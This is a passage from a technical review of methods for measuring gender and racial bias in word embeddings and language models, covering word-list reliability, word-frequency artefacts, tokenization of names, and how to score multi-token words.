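$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected from chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If half the labels are male, two annotators who guess will agree 50% of the time, and a kappa of 0.45 means 72.5% agreement. Two gender pairs with that kappa would give opposite directions for more than a quarter of the professions.

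| Scoring method | Kappa across ten pairs | Professions with one direction for all ten | Changes of pair that shift the score by one standard deviation or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT association | 0.45 | about a quarter | 69% |
| RIPA | 0.42 | about a quarter | 66% |
| Neighbourhood score | 0.29 | under 15% | 71% |

By a common convention, 0.29 is "fair" agreement and the other two values are "moderate". A sign change matters little if a profession's score is close to zero, but the last column shows that many of the shifts are large. The standard deviation in that column comes from the scores of 48,088 common words. Two unrelated scores drawn from a bell curve would differ by at least one standard deviation only 48% of the time. Either professions' scores are more spread out than those of ordinary words, or some pairs push professions as a whole towards one gender.

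Much of the disagreement arises because the word pairs define different gender directions. Subtracting *he* from *she*, *man* from *woman* and so on gives ten directions, whose average cosine similarity to one another is 0.5. That is high compared with the average of 0.00 for randomly chosen words, but it still corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Suppose that *professor* lies at 40 degrees to one of two such directions and at 100 degrees to the other. The cosines are 0.77 and −0.17, so the word scores as female with one pair and male with the other. If word vectors were spread evenly in all directions, two gender directions 60 degrees apart would give opposite signs for a third of all words. To reduce this to one word in ten, the directions would have to be at most 18 degrees apart, a cosine of at least 0.95. The same geometry applies to evaluative lists, because each pair of lists also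 reduces to a single direction.

The choice of pair mattered more than the choice between the two similar formulas. With the same pair, RIPA and the WEAT association agreed on direction with an average kappa of 0.83. Switching from *man/woman* to *king/queen* reversed the RIPA direction of 91 of the 320 professions, although Ethayarajh and colleagues had given this switch as an example of a harmless change. Agreement between a pair and its capitalized form averaged only about 0.4. For *gal/guy* and *Gal/Guy* it was 0.03 with the WEAT association, perhaps because *Guy* is also a man's name.

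These comparisons don't show which pairs are right, so Zhang and colleagues also tested words with a known gender. On 26 animal names such as *hen* and *rooster*, the WEAT association had an average kappa of 0.42 with the correct answer, or about 71% correct. On 58 words for traits that a 1974 psychological inventory treats as masculine or feminine, such as *assertive* and *compassionate*, the average was 0.17, or roughly 59% correct. The trait result is ambiguous because news text may not follow a stereotype from 1974. The animal names are a fairer test, although some, such as *lion*, can refer to either sex.

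*She/he* and *man/woman* were among the most stable pairs, but *man/woman* did little better than chance on the traits, where *mother/father* did best. A stable pair can therefore miss the stereotype that a researcher wants to measure.

### Three kinds of consistency

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, tested the same three scoring methods with 23 gender pairs. They trained 192 embeddings, 32 for each combination of two training methods and three text collections. The embeddings in each group differed only in their random seed.

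Their test-retest check tested whether a word keeps its score when the embedding is retrained from a different seed. They used the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores vary mostly because the items measured differ, and close to 0 when they vary mostly because of retraining. Most words and pairs scored above 0.6, which counts as at least moderate repeatability. Rare words were less repeatable. In one set of embeddings trained on Wikipedia, 0.01% of 10,000 common words (about one word) scored below 0.5, compared with 0.1% of the full vocabulary. Singular pairs such as *boy/girl* were significantly more repeatable than plural ones such as *boys/girls*.

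Agreement between scoring methods was low for most words and pairs, even though the methods' scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 across words. These correlations show that the methods rank words similarly. Agreement on a single word, measured by the intraclass correlation, depends on whether the methods' scores for it change in the same way from pair to pair. It also falls if one method's scores are more spread out than another's. Changing the formula may therefore alter one profession's profile across the pairs while leaving the ranking of professions largely intact.

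Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha to measure internal consistency, the agreement between the items on a list. Values of 0.7 or more count as acceptable, and the 23 gender pairs mostly met this threshold. Most of the eight-word target lists from the WEAT study, such as *career* and *science*, did too, though the results depended on the text. The mathematics list, for example, was consistent in posts from a science forum but not in those from a history forum.

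This seems to contradict the finding that gender pairs often disagree. The explanation lies in how alpha works. For $k$ items with equally spread scores and an average correlation of $\bar r$,

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}.$$

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 between pairs is enough for an alpha of 0.7. Any two pairs may disagree about *professor*, but the average of all 23 can still be fairly stable. Du and colleagues did not test whether that average measures gender bias.

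### What a longer list cures

Using many pairs is the most obvious remedy, and it works against random error. Suppose that the score from word or pair $i$ is the true association plus a slant $c$ that all the items share plus a random error $e_i$. The average over $n$ items is

$$\text{true association} + c + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i.$$

If the random errors are independent, their average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of items. An error of 0.10 for one item falls to 0.02 for 25 items, but a slant of 0.05 shared by all the items stays at 0.05. The slant is smaller than the random error for one item and larger than it for 25, where it can be mistaken for a finding. Cronbach's alpha can't reveal this problem, because a shared slant makes the items agree more.

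Short word lists give noisy bias scores. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* accounted for the variation between individual words instead of averaging it away. With the short lists that most studies use, it usually found no strong reason to claim systematic bias.

*Sexism in the Judiciary* (Baker Gillis, 2021) notes that many words in a widely used list of gender terms, including *mother*, *daughter*, *aunt* and *niece*, are also family words. This could push the female side away from employment words for reasons other than gender. The male list has *father*, *son*, *uncle* and *nephew*, so part of the family meaning should cancel. The remainder depends on how much more often *mother* appears in family contexts than *father* does, and adding *grandmother* and *grandfather* would not remove it.

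The same study, of 6.7 million American court decisions, combined these terms with the WEAT career list and found a bias against women of 0.03. Using only part of the career list reversed the result, to a bias against men of 0.013. Both values are well below the standard deviation of 0.07 for ordinary words in that embedding, which weakens the reversal as evidence.

### Where the lists come from

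In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited papers on bias measurement and traced their origins as far as they could. Some of the papers used more than one kind of source.

| Origin | Papers | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted from a collection of text | 7 | Unintended words get in unless someone checks |
| Earlier bias research | 7 | Words may be rarer or mean something else in the new text |
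| Psychology and other social sciences | 6 | Earlier validation may not carry over |
| The researchers' own choice | 5 | The researchers' own biases |
| Dictionaries and sentiment lexicons | 3 | Validation in a different domain |
| Crowd workers | 2 | Popular stereotypes |
| Census and other official records | 2 | Mostly American, with crude categories |

One crowd-checked list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so a test of whether a model associates women with domestic work would partly compare female words with themselves. A list for ugliness from the same source contains *fat* and *wrinkled*, so it would give heavier or older people a worse score even in a text that expressed no view of their looks.

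One study's lists of Black and white surnames, drawn from official records, share 19 of their 20 names. The only difference is that one list includes *Howard* and the other *Nelson*, so any score that compares the lists depends entirely on those two names.

Antoniak and Mimno propose a coherence test that would catch this. It ranks the whole vocabulary along the direction between two lists and measures how far apart the lists' average ranks are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Wikipedia text, the career and family lists scored 0.93 and the two surname lists 0.05. One pair of female and male lists scored 0.91, but another, with words such as *countrywoman* and *sororal*, scored only 0.38. A low score is a good reason to reject a pair of lists, but lists can score high without differing in the intended way. In newspaper text, a random list about similarities and distinctions and another about violent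 crimes scored almost 1.

A newer test has a similar limit. In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces*, Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues (2026) create artificial documents in which other words gradually replace the listed ones. They then measure how steeply the documents' similarity to the list's direction falls. A steep slope shows that the list defines its direction strongly, but a list of family words could also produce a steep slope.

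### Same label, different words

Antoniak and Mimno also tested the lists on small collections of text like those a social scientist might study. They used six "female" lists from earlier papers to ask whether women are portrayed more negatively in reviews of romance novels or in reviews of history and biography books. They measured each list's similarity to the average of WEAT's unpleasant words. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but their results varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so some lists showed a large difference between the genres and others showed no significant difference.

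Not all of these lists are real substitutes for one another. Four consist mainly of general words such as *woman*, *she* and *daughter*. A fifth has words for particular kinds of women, such as *nun*, *heroine* and *businesswoman*, and the sixth has stereotypically female jobs such as *nanny* and *receptionist*. It would be strange if they all produced the same result. The experiment still shows that reusing a list because of its label is risky.

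Another experiment changed only how the words were paired. In embeddings trained on *New York Times* articles, subtracting *he* from *she*, *man* from *woman* and so on gave differences with one dominant common direction, which separated female words from male ones. When the pairs were shuffled, so that *herself* might be paired with *man*, no single direction dominated, probably because the differences now mixed gender with grammar. For words about wealth and poverty, however, shuffled pairs shared a stronger common direction than natural pairs such as *richest/poorest*. The result for WEAT's pleasant and unpleasant words also depended on how they were paired.

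This problem affects only methods that look for a common direction among the differences, as RIPA does when it has several pairs. The average of the differences is the same however the words are paired, so the pairing doesn't change the WEAT association or a mean log-probability score. This is a good reason to prefer averages for evaluative words without obvious partners.

### What the reproduction confirmed

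Van der Togt and colleagues rebuilt the *Bad Seeds* experiments from the published description because the original code was not public. They again found that natural gender pairs gave a clearer gender direction than shuffled ones, and that "female" lists from different papers gave very different scores. They also checked the origins of the lists against all 18 papers and confirmed the counts.

The reproduction only partly supported Antoniak and Mimno's general claim that a single direction explains less of the variation between two lists' words when the lists are more similar. They had reported a correlation of −0.67 in Wikipedia text. The reproduction found the same trend in Wikipedia and newspaper text, but the correlation was close to zero or slightly positive in the two sets of book reviews. Coherence, however, fell as similarity rose in all four collections.

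Van der Togt and colleagues could not match the original vocabulary sizes either. They counted 228,318 different words in the Wikipedia text, where the original had 546,828. The original paper also gave inconsistent cutoffs for dropping rare words, so they tried three. These problems don't undermine the main finding, but they show how many unreported choices can go into a score even when the word lists are public.

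Many word lists are not well documented. Antoniak and Mimno found some only inside program code, found contradictory versions of others, and could not find the full version of one. They advise researchers to publish every list with its origin and the reason for each choice, and to compare it with alternatives. Documentation doesn't make a list valid, but without it nobody else can test whether another list would change the result. A later section describes such a test for lists applied to logits.

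### Lists from the text and from language models

Researchers can take words from the text itself instead of choosing them by hand. Baker Gillis selected the 500 words that most distinguished sentences about men from sentences about women in the court decisions, and grouped them by theme. The employment words now showed a bias of 0.19 against women, and every word on the list was biased in the same direction. However, Baker Gillis had selected these words because they appeared disproportionately in sentences about men. Their agreement is partly a result of that selection, so it is weak evidence that the list is valid.

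Language models can produce far longer lists. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) asked two models, both since superseded, for words that refer to women or men. They compared the output with a published list that a human check had reduced to 171 pairs.

| List | Female words | Male words | Share of the reference list covered |
|---|---|---|---|
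| Llama 3.3 70B | 589 | 426 | 53% female, 54% male |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,154 | 1,358 | 80% female, 84% male |
| GPT-4.1 after filtering and human checking | 142 | 142 | 56% female, 56% male |

A single annotator rejected 182 of the 324 pairs that remained after the researchers selected the most frequent words from GPT-4.1's output. The words removed from the lists for other groups show why this check matters. They included *European* for Christians, *conservative* for Jews and *respected* for old people, which are associations, not names for the groups. A longer list from the same model could well contain more such words. A single annotator can also introduce a slant, so a second one would have been useful.

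Adding synonyms automatically has the same weakness, because it mostly produces variants of terms earlier researchers thought of and adds few of the terms they missed. *Purdah and Patriarchy*, a 2025 study of South Asian biases, used a dictionary of synonyms to expand a list of bias terms from 342 to 923. It ended up with 230 to 350 terms for each female identity and 130 to 230 for each male one, and attributes the differences to gaps in the existing literature.

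Running a generator several times measures its randomness. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) had a language model write positive and negative variants of nine concepts in a hiring task, using three random seeds. The bias estimates had an average standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points across seeds. The estimated effect of Spanish-language ability was 2.6, 1.4 and 0.7 points, so the largest estimate was almost four times the smallest. A slant built into the generator would affect every run, so repetition would not reveal it.

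Görge and colleagues also checked how long their gender list needed to be. Their score measures how unequally a text mentions the groups, and each word added beyond the first 30 changed it by less than 0.00001. The score settles quickly because it counts occurrences, and a few common words such as *he* and *she* account for most of them. WEAT and the mean log-probability score give every listed word equal weight, so adding a rare word can change the result as much as adding a common one.

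## First names: word frequency and tokenization

Rare target words also distort scores. Comparing two groups on the same word lists cancels the base rates of the evaluative words, but it doesn't correct for how common the groups' names are. In a study of American cities, name frequency accounted for most of what a bias score seemed to predict.

### Black names on Twitter

Van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, asked whether prejudice is stronger in places where tweets associate Black names with unpleasant words. They collected 1.12 billion tweets, posted between 2010 and 2014, from 214 metropolitan areas. Most areas had too few tweets to train a good embedding from scratch, so they first trained a word2vec model on 1 million tweets from all the areas. They then trained a separate copy of that model further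 for each area, using 500,000 local tweets. They ran WEAT on each copy with the names and the pleasant and unpleasant words from the 2017 study, and averaged the results of five repetitions.

They then used each area's score to predict five measures of racial animus in a regression. They standardized every variable, so a coefficient of 0.23 means that an area one standard deviation higher in WEAT bias is, on average, 0.23 standard deviations higher on the animus measure. Asterisks mark p-values below 0.05.

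| Controls | Implicit bias (IAT) | Explicit bias | Racial resentment | Opposition to affirmative action | Residential segregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.23* | 0.23* | −0.19* | −0.23* | −0.19* |
| Standard | 0.22* | 0.14* | −0.10* | −0.18* | −0.12* |
| Black share of population | 0.12* | 0.16* | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Black share of name mentions | 0.06 | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.08 | −0.12 |

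The standard controls are poverty, population, density, education, rural share and region. The regressions in the last two rows each use a single control instead. None of the five links is significant once the regression includes how often local tweets mention Black names relative to white ones.

Three of the correlations had the wrong sign from the start. Areas with more racial resentment had *less* anti-Black bias as measured by WEAT. A researcher who checked the score only against the IAT would have found a correlation that remained positive after six sensible controls, and could easily have taken it as evidence of convergent validity.

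Van Loon and colleagues attribute the result to two known facts. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to place words of similar frequency near each other. Rare names therefore end up closer to the unpleasant words. In areas where few Black people live, tweets rarely mention Black names, so the WEAT score rises regardless of local attitudes. The Black share of an area's population explains more than half of the variation in the share of name mentions that are Black names.

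They conclude that the score is only a noisy measure of how rare Black names are, but the regression alone doesn't quite establish this. The coefficient for segregation is −0.12 both with the standard controls and with name frequency. It is significant only with the standard controls, because the margin of error is larger with name frequency. Name frequency is also so closely tied to where Black Americans live that controlling for it could remove a real association along with a false one. Showing that frequency alone can produce a bias score requires a text with no associations in it.

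### Shuffled Wikipedia

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, made such a text from the English Wikipedia. They used WEAT to compare how strongly each of 222,144 words was associated with eight female words, such as *she* and *daughter*, and with eight male words. In the ordinary text, common words were more strongly associated with the male words in both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words with the female words in GloVe. This pattern could have reflected Wikipedia's content, since common words might really occur more often in male contexts.

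They then moved every word to a random position, trained new embeddings on the result, and repeated this with five different shuffles. Male bias still grew with word frequency, and the effect sizes were large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times.

Shuffling the corpus leaves each word's frequency unchanged but makes its neighbours random, so *she* is no more likely to appear near *nurse* than near *battle*. A sound measure of association should therefore give both words a score close to zero, with some random scatter. A score that rises steadily with frequency must come from the method, because nothing else in the shuffled text could produce it. The likely cause is that *he* occurs 11.8 million times in the corpus and *she* only 3.5 million times, so the vectors of other very common words end up closer to *he*.

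The experiment proves that the artefact exists, but it doesn't show how much of a score in ordinary text comes from frequency, because real associations also shape the vectors there.

In a companion experiment, *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) changed the frequency of one word at a time. They deleted random sentences containing *he* until it occurred 1 million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, which barely affected *she*, and retrained the embeddings. Because the remaining sentences were a random sample, *he* still appeared in the same contexts on average. In GloVe, when *he* was rare enough, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*, while *lioness* could score as more male than *wrestler*. In FastText, another embedding method, every word eventually leaned female.

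The same thing happened with *african* and *european*, and with *rich* and *poor*, which is close to an evaluative pair. Each experiment used one word per side, but longer lists would not remove the problem if the words on one list were generally more common than those on the other. Similarity depended on word frequency in shuffled text under all 78 combinations of training settings that the researchers tried.

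### Counting co-occurrences directly

Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues compared the embedding score with one based on pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(x,Y) = \log \frac{P(x,Y)}{P(x)\,P(Y)}.$$

Here $P(x,Y)$ is the probability that the word $x$ appears within a few words of any word on list $Y$. The bias score is the difference between two such values, and it simplifies:

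$$\text{PMI}(x,A) - \text{PMI}(x,B) = \log \frac{P(x \mid A)}{P(x \mid B)}.$$

The frequency of the target, $P(x)$, appears in both terms and cancels. Dividing by $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ corrects for one list being more common than the other. For a single pair of words, the result is the ratio that RIPA estimates from an embedding, but a researcher can calculate it by counting.

In shuffled text, the two probabilities in the ratio differ only by chance, so the score should be about zero for both common and rare words. Valentini and colleagues found no clear trend with frequency in either the ordinary or the shuffled text. Scores skewed slightly male at every frequency, and those of rare words varied widely because they depended on a handful of co-occurrences.

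PMI registers only direct co-occurrence, so if a text often describes a group as *dreadful* and the list contains only *awful*, the score doesn't change. An embedding would place the two words close together. Lists used with PMI therefore need more synonyms, and the researcher has to choose each one. PMI also requires access to the text. A historian studying newspapers has that access, but outsiders can't search the training data of most commercial language models, so they can't use PMI there.

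### ClinicalBERT and its training notes

Researchers can obtain the hospital notes used to train the language model ClinicalBERT, so they can compare its probabilities with word counts in the notes. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) took 98 sentences from the notes and inserted patient descriptions covering four racial groups and two genders. Soetan then hid one word, such as *agitated* or *refused*, and compared the probability the model gave that word for each patient description with the probability it gave for a white man.

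Of 32 significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word counts. For Black patients, 12 of 15 were. *Refused*, for example, occurs 15.38 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.75 times in those about white patients, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for a Black woman than for a white man. Soetan concludes that most of the bias arises inside the model and little comes from the training text.

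The evidence for that conclusion is weak. If the model's differences were unrelated to the counts, about half would disagree with the counts by chance, and 21 or more of 32 would do so about 5.5% of the time, even if the findings were independent. The comparison also ignores the size of each difference, so the small gap for *agitated* (4.62 occurrences per 10,000 tokens for Black patients and 4.38 for white patients) counts as much as the doubling for *refused*. Soetan calls every disagreement "bias amplification", although amplifying a bias would normally mean making it larger in the same direction. The paper also reports 32 significant findings in one place and 17 in another.

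A bigger problem is that Soetan took the patients' race from the hospital's admission records, while the model could learn only from the notes. If a note never mentions that a patient is Black, the model can't associate the note's words with Black patients, so counting those words doesn't measure what the model could have learned from the notes. A fairer benchmark would count how often *refused* appears near *Black* and near *white* in the notes, as PMI does.

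### Which names have their own token

Tokenizers build their vocabularies from strings that occur often, so they tend to keep common names whole and split rarer ones. For example, a tokenizer may have a single token for *Emily* but split *Emilee* into *Emi* and *lee*.

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) checked 497,583 first names, mostly from Florida's voter register, against the tokenizers of 12 models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and only 4,052 were a single token in all 12. Among 7,469 common names clearly associated with one race and gender, the share that were single tokens differed sharply between groups.

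| Names associated with | Number of names | Single token in at least one tokenizer | Single token in all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,433 | 64.8% | 14.9% |
| White women | 2,100 | 35.1% | 5.0% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men | 286 | 57.3% | 10.8% |
| Asian and Pacific Islander women | 289 | 35.6% | 6.9% |
| Hispanic men | 637 | 37.5% | 3.6% |
| Hispanic women | 1,197 | 16.7% | 2.5% |
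| Black men | 648 | 25.2% | 2.9% |
| Black women | 879 | 12.1% | 1.4% |

With men's and women's names combined, 47.2% of white-associated names are a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 17.6% of Black-associated names. The rate is also higher for white-associated names in each of the 12 tokenizers. Several models share a tokenizer, and the 12 give only eight distinct patterns, so they are not 12 independent cases.

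Part of the gap reflects the frequency and length of the names. In the raw percentages, a Black-associated name has about a quarter of the odds of being a single token (odds ratio 0.24). After controls for frequency, length and gender, the ratio rises to 0.42 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.50). But frequency here means how many people have the name, not how often it appears in the text used to build the tokenizer. Black-associated names may well appear less often in web text than the number of people who have them would suggest. If so, text frequency could explain much of the remaining gap.

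### Whether the split changes the score

An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, tested whether tokenization affects a model's behaviour. They used multiple-choice questions about social situations, varied the person's name in each question, and offered wrong answers containing words such as *violent* or *quiet*. For each of 686 names, they recorded how often a fine-tuned BERT model chose a wrong answer containing each word. They then tried to distinguish groups of names using only these error rates.

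The method separated most pairs of name groups almost perfectly. It distinguished Black women's names from white women's names when both were a single token, and it distinguished one-token from three-token names among Black women, so neither race nor token count alone explains the differences. Both patterns were weaker in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The method shows that a model treats two sets of names differently, but not which set it treats worse.

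Nayeem and Rafiei used a measure closer to a word-list score. They built 200 pairs of names matched by race, gender, frequency and length, with one name in each pair a single token and the other split into two or three. The prompt described an applicant or patient and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". They read the probabilities of adjectives such as *excellent* and *lacking* from a middle layer of the model, weighted each by the adjective's strength in a sentiment lexicon, and added them up. On the 100 pairs they held out for the final test, the single-token names scored an average of 0.131 higher for promise as a student.

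The models varied widely around that average, with 0.366 in Qwen, 0.026 in Llama and 0.001 in Ministral. The effect also changed by the final output, where logit scores are read. There, the gap in promise was smaller, and the gaps for job competence and clinical concern were reversed.

The single-token names also scored higher on clinical concern at the middle layer. The words that raise that score are *worried*, *ill* and *sick*, so the models were not simply giving these names more positive adjectives. The formula may partly explain the higher scores. It adds up probabilities, and all four of the study's adjective lists have more words that raise the score than words that lower it, so anything that makes every listed adjective more likely will usually raise the score. A difference between mean log-probabilities would cancel that effect.

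If most of the white names in a test are single tokens and most of the Black names are split into several, the test can't separate the effect of race from the effect of tokenization. Matching the names by number of tokens helps, but the matching has to be redone for every model. For example, *Nancy* is one token in BERT, but An and Rudinger report that GPT-2 splits it into *N* and *ancy*.

### The probability a string gains from being one token

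Names usually appear in the prompt, whereas the model has to predict the evaluative words, so tokenization directly affects the probabilities of those words. In principle it shouldn't, because an ideal model would give a string the same probability however it was split into tokens. If *hello* is a single token in one vocabulary and *he* plus *llo* in another, the probability of *he* times the probability of *llo* after *he* would equal the probability of *hello*.

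Comparing words that have their own token with words that don't isn't enough to show how far real models fall short of this ideal, because words with their own token are more common. Training every model twice would be too expensive. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making use of how tokenizers choose their vocabulary. The usual algorithms start with single characters and repeatedly merge the pair of existing pieces that is most frequent or has the highest score, until the vocabulary reaches a preset size, such as 32,000.

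Running the algorithm past that limit shows which strings it would have added next. The strings just before and just after the cutoff are almost equally common, and they differ mainly in whether they have a token. Lesci and colleagues plotted each string's average log-probability against its position in this order and measured the jump at the cutoff. Economists use this method, called regression discontinuity, to study questions like the effect of narrowly passing an exam.

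In a model with 57 million parameters, the average log-probability was −7.72 for strings just inside the vocabulary and −10.60 for those just outside. The difference was 2.88, so having its own token made a string more than 17 times as probable. In a model with 850 million parameters, the difference was about 1, or a factor of 2.7. It was similar at 340 million and didn't shrink as training went on, so larger models may not remove it altogether. Word frequency also seems to influence larger models less. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* found that a frequency-related parameter changed their predictions less than it changed those of smaller models.

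These models are tiny by current standards and were trained on English text, and the estimate applies to strings near the cutoff, which are fairly rare. Even so, a difference of 1 would matter to a word-list score. If two of ten negative words have no token of their own, the negative average falls by 0.2, and every group looks 0.2 more favoured.

A constant penalty, like other base rates, cancels when two groups are compared on the same words. But Lesci and colleagues also found that the probabilities of strings without their own token vary much more across contexts. An average of log-probabilities gives each word equal weight, so split words may contribute more than their share of the difference between two groups.

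### Three ways to score a split word

A researcher who keeps split words on the list has to combine the probabilities of each word's pieces into one. In an invented example, a negative word has three pieces with probabilities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.90, each given the pieces before it. Another word on the list is a single token with a probability of 0.004, which has a natural log of −5.52.

| Method | Log score of the split word | Equivalent probability | More probable word |
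|---|---|---|---|
| First piece only | −3.91 | 0.0200 | Split word |
| Product of the pieces | −7.01 | 0.0009 | Single-token word |
| Average log-probability per piece | −2.34 | 0.0965 | Split word |

Using only the first piece takes just one prediction, but the score includes the probability of every other word that starts with that piece. It therefore never underestimates a split word's probability, and here it is 22 times the product of the pieces' probabilities. If the first piece is *dis*, a group's name could also raise the score for *dishonest* merely because *district* has become more likely.

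Multiplying the probabilities of a word's tokens follows the rules of probability and is usually the best choice. The result is low in the sense that a split word gets less probability than it would as a single token.

Averaging is common for comparing long answers of different lengths, but it works badly for single words. Once a model has produced the first pieces of a word, the rest are often nearly certain, and these easy predictions pull the average up. In the example, the split word looks 107 times as probable as it is. Averaging also weakens any real association. If a group's name doubles the probability of the first piece and doesn't change the others, the log of the product rises by 0.69, but the average rises by only 0.23. A list with many split words on the negative side would understate negative associations.

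### Spaces and capital letters

Even the product of a word's token probabilities isn't exactly the probability of the word. Most tokenizers attach the space to the front of the next word, so tokens mark where a word begins but not where it ends. GPT-2 splits *matron* into *mat* and *ron*, so the probability of *mat* includes all the cases in which the word continues. Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, point out that *matron* can therefore never be more probable than *mat*, even in "I was a … in France", where *mat* makes no sense. For the same reason, the probabilities of all possible words can add up to more than one.

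Pimentel and Meister (2024), in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*, derived essentially the same correction independently. Write $c$ for the context and $s_1, \dots, s_k$ for the pieces of the word $w$. Then

$$p(w \mid c) = p(s_1, \dots, s_k \mid c) \times \frac{p(\text{new word} \mid c, w)}{p(\text{new word} \mid c)},$$

where "new word" means that the next token starts one. Suppose that *mat* has a probability of 0.004 and *matron* 0.003, and that the next token starts a new word 20% of the time after *mat* but 99% of the time after *matron*. If the denominator is close to 1, the corrected values are 0.0008 and 0.0030, and *matron* is now the more probable word.

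For a word-list score, the denominator is the same for every listed word, so it cancels between the lists. The numerator doesn't cancel, and it matters most for short words that begin longer ones. Many bias templates end with the adjective, so the next token is likely to be a full stop, which has no leading space. A program that recognizes the end of a word only by a leading space on the next token would wrongly treat "good." as an unfinished word.

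Both papers applied the correction to research on reading and language. It changed the measurements significantly, but Pimentel and Meister found that the conclusions of the two studies they repeated still held. Neither paper examined bias scores.

Leading spaces can cause a cruder error. The token for *good* in mid-sentence normally includes the space before it, so it differs from the token for *good* at the start of a text. If a template ends with a stray space, the usual mid-sentence token no longer fits. The researcher then measures either a double space followed by *good* or a version of the word that rarely appears in that position in the training data. Lesci and colleagues describe mismatches like this as misuse of the tokenizer, not as a bias of the model.

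Capitalization adds more versions. *Good*, *good* and *GOOD* can all have separate tokens, each with and without a leading space. Nayeem and Rafiei tried eight such variants of every name. GPT-4's tokenizer has a single token for at least one variant of 8,685 names, but only 5,051 names have one for the form that normally appears mid-sentence, with a leading space and an initial capital. For DeepSeek the counts are 4,998 and zero, though the zero looks more like an artifact of the test than a property of the vocabulary. The split of *Nancy* into *N* and *ancy* also has no leading space, so GPT-2 may well keep the name whole in running text.

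When *Good* and *good* are both plausible continuations, as they might be after a colon, it makes sense to add their probabilities before taking the logarithm. The objection to adding the probabilities of *good* and *wonderful* doesn't apply, because *Good* and *good* are the same word.

### Masked models and AmchiBias

Models such as BERT predict hidden, or masked, tokens from the words on both sides, so their token probabilities can't be multiplied in order as they can for a model that predicts text from left to right. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) proposed masking each token of a sentence in turn and adding up the log-probabilities of the correct tokens. The total is called a pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) because it isn't the logarithm of a true probability.

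Kauf and Ivanova (2023) showed in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring* that scoring a word by hiding one token at a time overrates words split into several tokens. BERT splits *souvenir* into *so*, *uven* and *ir*. When only *so* is hidden, the model can easily predict it from *uven* and *ir*. The same is true of the other two pieces, so the word gets a high score even where it is surprising.

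Hiding the whole word at once has the opposite fault. The model then has to guess *ir* without knowing that *so* and *uven* come before it, and the score is too low. Kauf and Ivanova's solution, PLL-word-l2r, hides the current piece and any later pieces of the same word but leaves the earlier ones visible:

$$\text{PLL}_{\text{l2r}}(S) = \sum_{w}\sum_{t} \log p\left(s_{w,t} \mid S \text{ without } s_{w,t}, s_{w,t+1}, \dots\right),$$

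where $s_{w,t}$ is piece $t$ of word $w$ in the sentence $S$. For *souvenir*, the model predicts *so* with all three pieces hidden, *uven* after seeing *so*, and *ir* after seeing both. Of the three methods, this one agreed best with word frequency and with GPT-2's sentence scores. On a standard grammar test its advantage was small: BERT's accuracy was 84.7%, compared with 84.2% for the original method and 83.1% for hiding the whole word.

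*AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) uses PLL-word-l2r because few models have a single token for groups such as the Tarvottis (seafarers) or Mundkars (tenants). The original scoring method would have inflated the scores of sentences that mention them. The test has 313 pairs of sentences about social groups in the Indian state of Goa, in English and Konkani. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group, as in "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" and "Many Gaudas own ancestral houses". The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the stereotypical sentence is more likely under the model, so 50% indicates no preference.

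In English, the five models scored between 50.2% and 62.3%. Models that broke the groups' names into more pieces tended to show less bias, with a correlation of −0.82. In Konkani the correlation was 0.43. With only five models, neither correlation is statistically significant. Training data could also explain the English result, since a model trained on more Indian text is likely both to keep these names whole and to have learned the stereotypes.

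PLL-word-l2r corrects how the pieces of a name are combined, but it doesn't make two names comparable. As Barbosa and colleagues define it, the total includes the name itself, so a sentence about a well-known group can score higher just because the group's name is common or has its own token. Scoring only the words that the two sentences share would remove the name's own probability but keep its effect on the rest of the sentence.

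### What a single-token filter removes

Many studies use only single-token evaluative words, which avoids the question of how to combine a word's pieces. This may be a reasonable trade-off for a rough measure of general approval.

The single-token rule reduces content validity because it removes rarer and more specific words, which are often the ones that express a particular stereotype. It probably removes more negative words than positive ones, because negative words are less common on average and many consist of a prefix and a positive word, such as *untrustworthy*. Nayeem and Rafiei allowed up to ten adjectives on each side, but after this rule and several other filters, the list for promise as a student had five favourable words and only three unfavourable ones: *weak*, *lacking* and *inadequate*.

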